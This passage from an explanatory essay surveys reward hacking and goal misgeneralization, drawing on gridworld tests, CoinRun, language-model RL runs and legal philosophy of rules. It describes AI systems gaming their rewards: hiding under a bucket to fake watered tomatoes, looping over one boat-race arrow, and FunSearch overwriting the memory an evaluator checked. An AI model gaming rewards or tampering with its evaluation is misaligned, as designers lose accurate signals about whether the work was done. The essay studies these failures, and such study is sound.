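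Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2k$ states, where $k$ is the maximum number of corrupt states, so that most of the observations are correct. Human demonstrations, stories and careful evaluations could all provide such observations, giving the agent evidence beyond the ordinary reward. But the proof assumes that errors depend on which state the agent is in. If every evaluation repeats the same oversight by a designer, the majority will be wrong.

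### How much a safe proxy can leave out

If the agent cannot correct a faulty reward, the designer might try to write a simple one that is at least never misleading. Skalse and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking compares a proxy reward with a true one, examined when this is possible. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

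$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. The pair can still be unhackable if one function rates two policies as equal and the other doesn't.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans a room or leaves it alone, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The numbers in brackets are the rewards for the three rooms, in that order.

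| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | Leaving out one room never reverses a ranking |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above bedroom plus kitchen (1 to 0), but the true values are 1 and 2 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Any two rooms are truly worth more than any one |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | The proxy ranks attic plus bedroom above the kitchen (2 to 1), but the true values are 2.5 and 3 |

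The last two rows have the same proxy and differ only in how much the designer cares about the kitchen. A robot trained on that proxy would receive identical rewards in both cases.

The two pairs are unhackable only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it uncleaned. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. In the first row, a policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected return of 0.5 under both reward functions. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4. The second policy therefore has a higher true return than the first but a lower proxy return.

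Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning those that choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Otherwise, some change in policy raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. Each non-constant reward function therefore has a direction in which its expected return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one return and lower the other, and stochastic policies allow small changes in every direction. The result also holds for policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic, because those sets still leave room for such changes.

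A reward that can never mislead across all stochastic policies has to contain the designer's complete ranking of behaviour rather than a summary of it. This matters for policy-gradient methods because they train stochastic policies, although a real network can represent only a subset of all stochastic policies.

If the robot is instead limited to a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward nearly always exists. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, which includes the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. This correction is minor, but the paper also extends the theory to agents that plan using a learned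 model of how the world behaves. Even when the reward is correct, such an agent may prefer a worse policy because its model wrongly predicts that the policy will do well. For these agents, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts any reversed ranking, even between policies that training would never find. They also point out that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism, that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not tell us whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful.

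*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen could be acceptable, because the robot that maximises it cleans at least two rooms, while a reference robot averages one and a half. This is probably closer to what most designers care about. But only someone who knows the true reward can check it, since the proxy returns would look the same whether or not the robot had neglected something important.

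### The bucket and the sprinkler

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the problem into a small game. The agent moves around a grid, waters tomato plants by walking onto them, and earns reward at each step for the number of tomatoes that look watered. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. One cell of the grid contains a bucket. When the agent walks into that cell, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered, though none has changed. A separate performance function, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

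After training for a million steps each, the reinforcement learning algorithms A2C and Rainbow both collected high reward by altering what they observed, but scored poorly on the hidden measure.

Leike and colleagues raise an objection to their own test, asking how an agent should know that the bucket only changes its observation and is not a clever solution, such as turning on a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes. While the agent stays in the bucket's cell, both would produce the same observation and the same reward.

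The agent could learn more by stepping out from under the bucket. After 50 steps there, it would come out to find that about 78% of the tomatoes that started out watered had dried, whereas with a sprinkler they would still be wet. A good enough learner could therefore work out how the bucket affects the garden. It still couldn't learn whether the designer minds about dry tomatoes that nobody can see, because the reward is for tomatoes that look watered, and all of them look watered from under the bucket.

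Leike and colleagues defend judging an agent by a measure it never observes, which may seem unfair to some readers, on the grounds that this situation is likely to arise in practice because real reward functions are usually only proxies. They also note that training doesn't correct a faulty reward the way it corrects clumsiness. An agent that keeps bumping into walls loses reward and so has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to repair a fault in the reward itself.

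Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the gridworld tests with language models, presenting each grid as text. Four models from 2025 played 100 episodes of each game, with at most 50 steps per episode. Their scores in the tomato game were as follows.

| Model | Tomatoes that looked watered (observed reward) | Tomatoes really watered (hidden reward) |
|---|---|---|
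| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. That interpretation may fit the scores, but it probably attributes too much to the models. The prompts gave them the grid, the symbol for their own position, the four possible moves and their last few steps, but did not mention any reward or tomatoes that needed water. A model that ended up under the bucket could not have known that it was scoring well, or that anyone wanted something else. The one model with no gap watered only slightly more than the others.

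Another of the games shows that an agent can score well without understanding the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a test of whether an agent resists interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it walked straight into the cell that shuts it down because it had mistaken the cell for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao used a small version of the boat race to test whether missing instructions explained the results. In this game a boat earns 3 points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction, so shuttling back and forth over one arrow earns as much as completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the hidden measure of progress without being told the task and 21.96 when the prompt asked for laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the task, apparently because it guessed the track's purpose from the layout. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear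 instructions are not the main cause, because Instruct with the instruction still did worse than Thinking without it. But the instruction raised Instruct's score by 31 points, and some of the remaining gap between the two models could come from a difference in steering skill.

Çağatan and Zhao's reinforcement learning runs are better evidence about reward, because in them the reward changed the models. They left out the tomato game for lack of computing power, but trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the boat race and three other games. In the boat race, the two largest sizes reached an observed reward of about 22 by going back and forth over one arrow, while their hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have brought the hidden score to about 50. Before training, both scores were low and close together, so the gap came from training. The hidden score did improve, from −23 for the 7-billion-parameter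 model, but it stopped far short of what the designer wanted. The models never tried completing laps during training, so the reward for doing so was never compared with the exploit's. Prompts that encouraged exploration, tested on a different game, only delayed the exploit.

### When the reward is correct

The problem remains even when rewards are correct. In the classic demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, of 10, as the designers intended. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, so "go right" earned the same reward as "reach the coin".

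The intended objective is underdetermined because the available data fit several objectives equally well. Choosing between two such objectives is like choosing between world A and world B. Both objectives predict the rewards perfectly, so the rewards, though all correct, provide no evidence for one over the other.

When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. It picked up some coins on the way, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

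Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from reward hacking because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward function, whereas an exploit scores well. In both cases, the training rewards did not distinguish the intended objective from another one.

A further test showed that the same data had led two parts of one agent to different objectives. The agent was trained using a policy and a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just beside the end wall, where the coin had always been, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The policy went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, whereas it would have stopped at the wall if it had learned to seek the positions the critic rated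 highest. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the policy something like "go right", and neither had learned "reach the coin".

When more than one objective fits the reward data, which one an agent learns depends on what is easiest to learn with its network and training algorithm. In one experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. People might disagree about which choice was right, because the training had never separated colour from shape.

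Placing the coin at random positions in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. These changes helped because they created levels where going right and reaching the coin earned different rewards.

That remedy works only if the designer can train on situations where the objectives call for different behavior, and if the reward is correct in those situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a training method that makes more use of such situations, states both assumptions and notes that reward functions may well be wrong in unusual cases. In the CoastRunners lagoon, racing and scoring points call for different behavior, but the reward there was wrong,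 so more training in the lagoon could only reinforce the unintended behavior.

Sometimes training cannot include the situations that would separate the intended policy from an unintended one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of sunshine, so they cannot reward a correct answer about it. After training, the system might report what it believes about the sunshine, or it might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both policies would have earned full reward in training.

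Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still produce an honest policy if honest reporting happens to be easier for the network to learn, just as going right was easier for another network to learn. A designer who gets an honest system this way has relied on something other than the feedback.

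### Features that predict the label

Researchers working on image classifiers had reached a similar conclusion two years before the CoinRun experiment. A classifier learns from labelled pictures and receives no reward, but training also pushes it towards whatever scores well. By 2019 it was well known that a change too small for a person to notice could make a good classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Many researchers regarded these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, as aberrations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifiers were responding to real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

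To test this, they took a picture, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until a standard classifier labelled it a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same for a whole training set. To a person, the photographs looked wrongly labelled. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful. Yet with the new labels chosen at random, it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and 87.9% from a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection. Classifiers trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

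A stricter version always replaced a given class label with the same wrong one, so every dog was labeled a cat, for instance. Because the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, a classifier that relied on them would have failed on ordinary pictures, but accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%. This version also addresses a weakness in the random one, where a little information from visible features can leak into the new labels.

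Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and as robust if it still does so after the worst small change an adversary could make. When training minimises ordinary classification error, they write, "no distinction exists between robust and non-robust features", and only usefulness counts. People look for ears and a tail in a picture of a dog, but training does not favour these over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well. Amodei and colleagues had made a very similar point about the buffer overflow three years earlier.

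The parallel with reward hacking is inexact. The invisible features predict the right label on ordinary pictures, so a classifier that uses them is doing what its training measured. In this respect, the classifier is more like the agent that ran to the right than like the boat in the lagoon.

Some adversarial examples use no generally useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged at the time that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had constructed such examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular trained network. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore too sweeping, although its experiment still shows that many of the patterns are real.

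Ilyas and colleagues also showed how to make a classifier rely on the features that people use. One method is to replace each training picture with a slightly altered version, chosen to be the one most likely to make the classifier err, so that fragile features stop being useful. Someone first has to specify which alterations count as small. The researchers describe this as adding a human prior to the training, since the labelled pictures do not contain that information.

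## What makes a solution unintended

The proofs about corrupt and proxy rewards assume a true reward function that gives every situation its proper value. In practice, someone has to judge whether the designer wanted what the system did. Knowing how the system found its solution doesn't help much, because the same kinds of search produce both exploits and some of the most admired discoveries in AI.

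### Discoveries and exploits from the same search

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, using a type of approach that players learn from a young age to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players thought the program's operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now consider the move reasonable. Silver's recollection appears in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Aaron Dharna and colleagues of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved.

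Agents learning to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recharged, so the agents avoided killing them, let the shields recover and then attacked again. In another experiment with the same game, agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting. Rewards rose, and the researchers at first thought training was going as planned.

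In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods often failed at this task, but the agent succeeded 40% of the time by staying on the first level, killing a yellow mould and eating it. This made the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually something next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as reaching the Oracle.

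The same system can find both intended and unintended solutions. Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses a language model to write and revise programs, which an automatic evaluator scores. It produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, saw it find where the computer's memory held the correct answer and change that memory to make the answer easier to match.

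Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether an exploit is good or bad depends on what one is judging. Their example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. This is a good sign to someone testing the learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to earn the reward, but it is a failure to someone who wants stacked blocks, and the fault lies in the design of the task. They put AlphaGo's Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and write that they have no objective way to distinguish such solutions.

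Surprise does not distinguish intended solutions from unintended ones. Move 37 surprised everyone, but DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, the rules of Go determine who has won, and nobody had a further purpose that the move could defeat. The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such bets because they thought of them as bad play, but the bets have since become much more popular at high stakes. In both games, people were wrong about what would work, but the designers got what they wanted. The StarCraft researchers were also wrong about what would work, but they did not get the agents they wanted, which were ones that could command an army.

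Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a "hack" is permissible for an agent instructed to maximise reward, and is negative only in relation to some external set of value judgements. Jeremy Bentham held that the game of push-pin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Roff adds the example of a father who plays push-pin and ignores his children. We object only because we think he ought to pursue something besides his own pleasure. This seems right, but it leaves open which external judgement counts and when someone must have made it.

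### What the designer had in mind

The obvious way to decide whether a solution is unintended is to compare it with what the designer wanted before the system ran. This works easily for the Lego block, because the designer wanted one block on top of the other from the start.

Behaviour that nobody foresaw is harder to classify. Sumeet Batra and colleagues were studying how a simulated humanoid robot might walk. Such experiments usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, since little useful learning happens after a fall. The researchers removed that rule to see what their algorithm, which looks for new ways of moving, would do. They were sorting gaits by how much of the time each foot was on the ground, and had assumed that a figure near zero was impossible. The robot immediately fell over and glided along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly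 touching the floor.

*AI Finds A Way* classes gliding on the hips as an exploit of a weakness in the environment, but little in the researchers' earlier intentions supports that label. They had asked for whatever gaits the algorithm could find, and they had no view about this one because it had not occurred to them.

A defender of this answer can reply that people intend more than they foresee. Someone who asks for a glass of water wants it free of poison, even if poison never crosses their mind. The same reply works fairly well for a controller that DeepMind trained with physicists in Lausanne to run a tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible, partly by using coils that were there for another purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody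 had ruled that out in advance, but the physicists presumably intended all along that the controller should not break the machine.

General intentions of this kind cover many unforeseen cases, but they are not enough when they conflict with each other. The physicists wanted a stable plasma and an undamaged machine, and any use of the coils causes some strain. They may have already decided how much extra strain a given gain in stability was worth, or they may never have needed to.

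### The written rule

A reward function can't be used to identify unintended solutions, because every exploit counts as a success under it. A designer who wanted to rely on a written rule to avoid questions about intention would need a separate instruction, such as a ban on using bugs in the simulator. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how much written rules can settle.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which a judge has to decide on grounds other than the word's meaning.

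Lon Fuller replied in the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that even the core meaning of a rule depends on its purpose. If citizens wanted to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial, it would be a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule would forbid it. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a late train, and a man who settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the law applies only to the passenger.

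In a well-known experiment from OpenAI, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A ban on using bugs would not obviously cover box-riding, since the movement rule worked as its programmers had written it. Whether the ban applies depends on its purpose, and the designers wanted strategies that people might try in a real game.

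Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a deeper worry about whether past use can fix a rule at all. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. We would say that they have always meant addition by "plus". A sceptic suggests that they meant "quaddition", written here as ⊕:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

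Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules, but for 68 and 57 one rule gives 125 and the other gives 5. It doesn't help for the person to say they had a method in mind, such as counting out two heaps and then counting the total, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Citing how the person is disposed to answer doesn't help either, because people are disposed to make mistakes and have no dispositions about numbers too long to read.

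A designer is in the same position. Suppose she has approved 500 short programs, each of which passed its tests and solved the problem. Her record fits both the standard "solve the problem" and the standard "solve the problem if the program is under 1,000 lines, and otherwise just pass the tests". The reward data discussed earlier also fit several objectives equally well, but an agent that learns only from rewards lacks information that the designer has. Kripke's problem goes further, because his sceptic may examine everything in the designer's past and mind, and still claims to find nothing that picks out one rule.

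Many philosophers reject that conclusion. David Lewis, for instance, argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some interpretations are better because they follow natural similarities between things, so "plus" means addition unless there is reason to think otherwise. That would rule out the 1,000-line standard, but it would not help with Fuller's truck, where both readings of the rule are natural, or with the agent that had learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Kripke himself responded that a person counts as following a rule only within a community that agrees on how to apply it. If so, the designer's notes and records are not enough, and we would also have to look at the people around her.

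### What the parts are for

Another approach is to look for the standard in the equipment. Philosophers of biology and technology have tried to explain how a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), proposed roughly that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan developed a related view in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), in which function depends on a history of copying. Manufacturers kept making toasters because earlier ones browned bread. A toaster that won't heat up therefore still has the function of browning bread, and it is malfunctioning whatever its owner thinks.

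This view is attractive because it makes some bugs a matter of fact. The function of a block of memory in the reward code is to hold certain data, so a buffer overflow is a malfunction. The function of the NetHack check is to detect that the player has reached the Oracle, and it fails when the player is hallucinating. The tokamak controller used coils for something other than their function.

But people make some of their best discoveries by using things for purposes their makers never considered. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments from standard laboratory parts. He gave it two crystals that could each produce a pair of entangled photons, whose properties are linked. Each pair could have three linked states, so Krenn thought the two pairs could produce at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but a week later the program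 had found a way to produce ten.

Krenn had expected each crystal to supply one pair of photons, but the crystals, like the tokamak's coils, did something other than their expected job. The program had arranged the light paths so that either crystal might have produced all the photons, and the uncertainty about which one did provided an extra form of entanglement. Krenn and his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, spent several days working out what had happened. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had connected with entanglement. Krenn's group generalised it by hand and found that it linked quantum optics to graph theory. Other groups confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

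A test based on function also misses exploits in which everything works properly. Recharging shields are a normal feature of StarCraft II, and neither the agents that farmed them nor the boat circling in the lagoon caused a malfunction. The reward did fail to perform its own function, which was to produce agents that fight well, but it has that function only because the designer gave it one. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas make this dependence explicit in *Technical Functions* (2010), where an artefact's function comes from a "use plan", the series of actions by which its designer expects users to reach some goal. The account therefore still relies on the designer's intention, including where that intention has gaps.

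### What the designer would say afterwards

In practice, researchers usually decide whether something is an exploit by watching it and reacting. This suggests another definition, that a solution is unintended if the designer would reject it on learning what it is. Unlike the other definitions, this one can be used to classify nearly every solution, because researchers can usually show the designer a recording and ask.

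According to Martin Riedmiller, who led the research, the Lausanne physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked the team not to use it again. The team took the extra coils away from the controller and retrained it successfully. Riedmiller said that reinforcement learning exploits everything it can "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended". Amodei and colleagues used similar wording in 2016, although here the people involved had no ready-made way to classify the strategy either.

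Designers also change their minds. Krenn at first thought his ten-dimensional result should have been impossible, then built a research programme on it. While testing the fighting game Street Fighter II, its developers noticed that a player could land a second blow before the opponent recovered from the first. They had not planned this but left it in as a hidden extra. Later versions displayed a count of the blows in each combination, and these "combos" became central to the genre.

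These changes of mind are of different kinds. Krenn wanted complex entanglement from the parts in his laboratory throughout, and he corrected a mistake about physics when he learned that the program had really found it. The makers of Street Fighter II already understood what the game was doing, but had to decide whether they wanted it. It is hard to believe that they already had an answer before they noticed the effect.

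Relying on later judgement can also mislead because the judge may be badly informed. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated hand and chose the better attempt at grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved until the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to see. The system may also influence the judge. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that gets good ratings by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Users might be sincerely pleased afterwards, but that would not show that the system had done what they wanted.

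The natural fix is to ask what the designer would say if they were fully informed and free of the system's influence. This is a better standard, but no actual person meets it, and two reasonable ways of informing someone might lead to different answers. It is still useful for recognizing which reactions to discount.

### How people fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract and ask what makes contracts work. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts almost never do this. Even an agreement as simple as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

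Some gaps in contracts exist because the parties could not think of everything, or because thinking and drafting take effort. Others concern things a court could not verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to have someone else decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these, including negative side effects the designer didn't foresee and the designer's plans to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

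Adding only the reward terms that are easy to write may not even help. Economists have shown that paying a teacher by test results can draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, strongly rewarding a self-driving car for speed could make it drive less cooperatively, because the designer has only an unreliable reward for cooperation.

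The paper's main example comes from Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Suppose each box earns a reward of 1, the direct route takes 15 steps, and the detour takes 17. With a discount factor of 0.99, going around the vase reduces the discounted reward for each box by about 0.02. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward at all, so the robot takes the direct route and knocks it over.

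A person doing the same job, under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases, walks around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms. If the worker broke the vase, a court might award damages, the employer might fire the worker or tell others, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. Any of these would easily outweigh the 0.02. Both parties can sign an incomplete contract because they know when they sign that laws and customs will supply such terms.

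Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that either a vase term in the reward or a general penalty for disturbing things would be enough, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase. If the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore recommend building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action. They consider it hopeless to write the norms themselves into the system.

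This explains well why the person and the robot behave differently, and it gives Kripke's community a practical role. But the worker can tell what others would condemn and also has reasons to care. A system might learn to predict condemnation from reading about human life and still have no reason to care about it. The proposal also works best where the community has a settled view. Most people know what to think about broken vases, but few have any view about riding boxes in a physics simulator, and evaluators of language models disagree about what counts as cheating. The parties to a contract could take such a disagreement to court, where the judge's ruling would partly create the answer.

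### Misunderstanding a request and exploiting its wording

It is also common for the opposite to happen, where everyone knows what a request means and someone gets round it anyway. A mother tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back, and the girl piles her toys on the bed. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, argue that this takes considerable skill. The child has to work out what her mother wants, notice that she herself wants something else, and weigh the downsides of giving in against those of refusing. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which tests whether language models do the same, adds that she must recognise the ambiguity in the instruction.

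Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 parents about 425 children. The parents said that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past, typically starting at five or six, peaking at seven or eight and declining around nine or ten. The starting age fits other evidence about when children become good at reasoning about what people know and mean. A few parents reported loopholes at the age of two, but Bridgers and colleagues think it more likely that those children had misunderstood.

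A parent who sees only the behaviour could easily confuse a loophole with a misunderstanding. In one story, a child who was told to stop playing on his Xbox picked up a PlayStation. A nine-year-old who heard it said that the child might get into no trouble, because he might have thought the ban covered only the Xbox, or into a little, because he might have done it deliberately. Adults who rated similar stories expected loopholes to bring less trouble than open disobedience, by about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 3, partly because the child can plausibly claim to have been confused. But a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her may end up in more trouble than if he had carried on hitting. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) report in *Skirting the Sacred* that moral violations make loopholes look worse.

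Motive is one way to tell a loophole from an honest misunderstanding. In *Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants, children predicted that other children would be more likely to use a loophole when their goals conflicted with the adult's. Honest confusion should produce inconvenient mistakes as well as convenient ones, so a child who misreads instructions only when the misreading lets her keep playing has probably understood them.

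None of this applies to the boat in the lagoon, which received no request that it could misread or twist. Bridgers and colleagues remarked in 2021 that current machines no more misunderstand on purpose than a collapsing bridge is lazy. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children and Large Language Models*, likewise call it anthropomorphic to describe AI systems as exploiting loopholes merely because the results look similar. A system that reads instructions in ordinary language could in principle misread or twist a request, and the outcome alone would not show which it had done.

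The children's behaviour is also evidence against taking Kripke's sceptic too far. A request can have a loophole only if it has an intended meaning. Whatever philosophers conclude about rules in general, what the mother wanted was definite enough for a six-year-old to identify and avoid doing.

### When the intention is unfinished

Hart returned to the park in *The Concept of Law* (1961), this time with an electrically powered toy car. The people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet, and had ordinary traffic in mind. They had never considered whether to give up some of that quiet so children could enjoy such toys. Hart said that rule-makers suffer from ignorance of fact and also from a "relative indeterminacy of aim". When the toy car turns up, they have to choose between quiet and the children's enjoyment, and that choice makes their original aim more definite.

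The tokamak can illustrate the difference between an aim that nobody has spelled out and an aim that is incomplete. Suppose the physicists value a controller at

$$\text{stability} - w \times \text{strain}$$

where $w$ is the importance they give to strain, and take three controllers with invented scores.

| Controller | Stability | Strain | Better than the ordinary coils if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coils only | 8 | 1 | – |
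| Extra coils | 10 | 5 | $w$ is below 0.5 |
| Extra coils at full power | 10 | 50 | $w$ is below about 0.04 |

If the physicists' decisions and beliefs so far put $w$ between 0.6 and 0.9, then using the extra coils was unintended, even though nobody had thought of it. If they only put $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7, running the coils at full power is still clearly unintended, but there is not yet a fact about whether moderate use is. In the real case, the physicists objected quickly and for a reason they already held, so their aim was probably definite enough. The hip-gliding robot and the double blow in Street Fighter II look more like cases where nobody had an answer.

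For the 2016 argument, this means that intent can be missing from the training data for two reasons. Often the designer has a definite wish that the reward fails to convey. This is true of the lagoon, the Lego block, the StarCraft agents that handed their battles to the game's own AI, and probably most of the exploits researchers discuss. In these cases, further evidence could give the agent the information it lacks. In other cases, the designer has not formed a wish that covers the situation. The agent then cannot learn her intent because she has none on the point, and even a perfect record of her thoughts would not help.

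This doesn't affect the impossibility results, which hold even when a complete true reward function exists. It is more of a problem for the more hopeful results. Everitt and colleagues' method for recovering the true reward function needs mostly correct observations of each state, but a state that nobody has evaluated, even in principle, has no correct observation to collect. An agent that assumed it did would treat a designer's hesitation as noise around a definite value.

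Incomplete intent is also less alarming than it may sound, since people who write contracts plan for it. They leave some questions open until they know more, and arrange for someone to answer them. A designer can do the same if the system shows her unfamiliar solutions before acting on them, or if she can check the results before they do much harm. The Lausanne physicists first saw their controller's strategy once it was running on their machine, and they could reject it because the coils had withstood it.

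## Learning the designer's intent from other evidence

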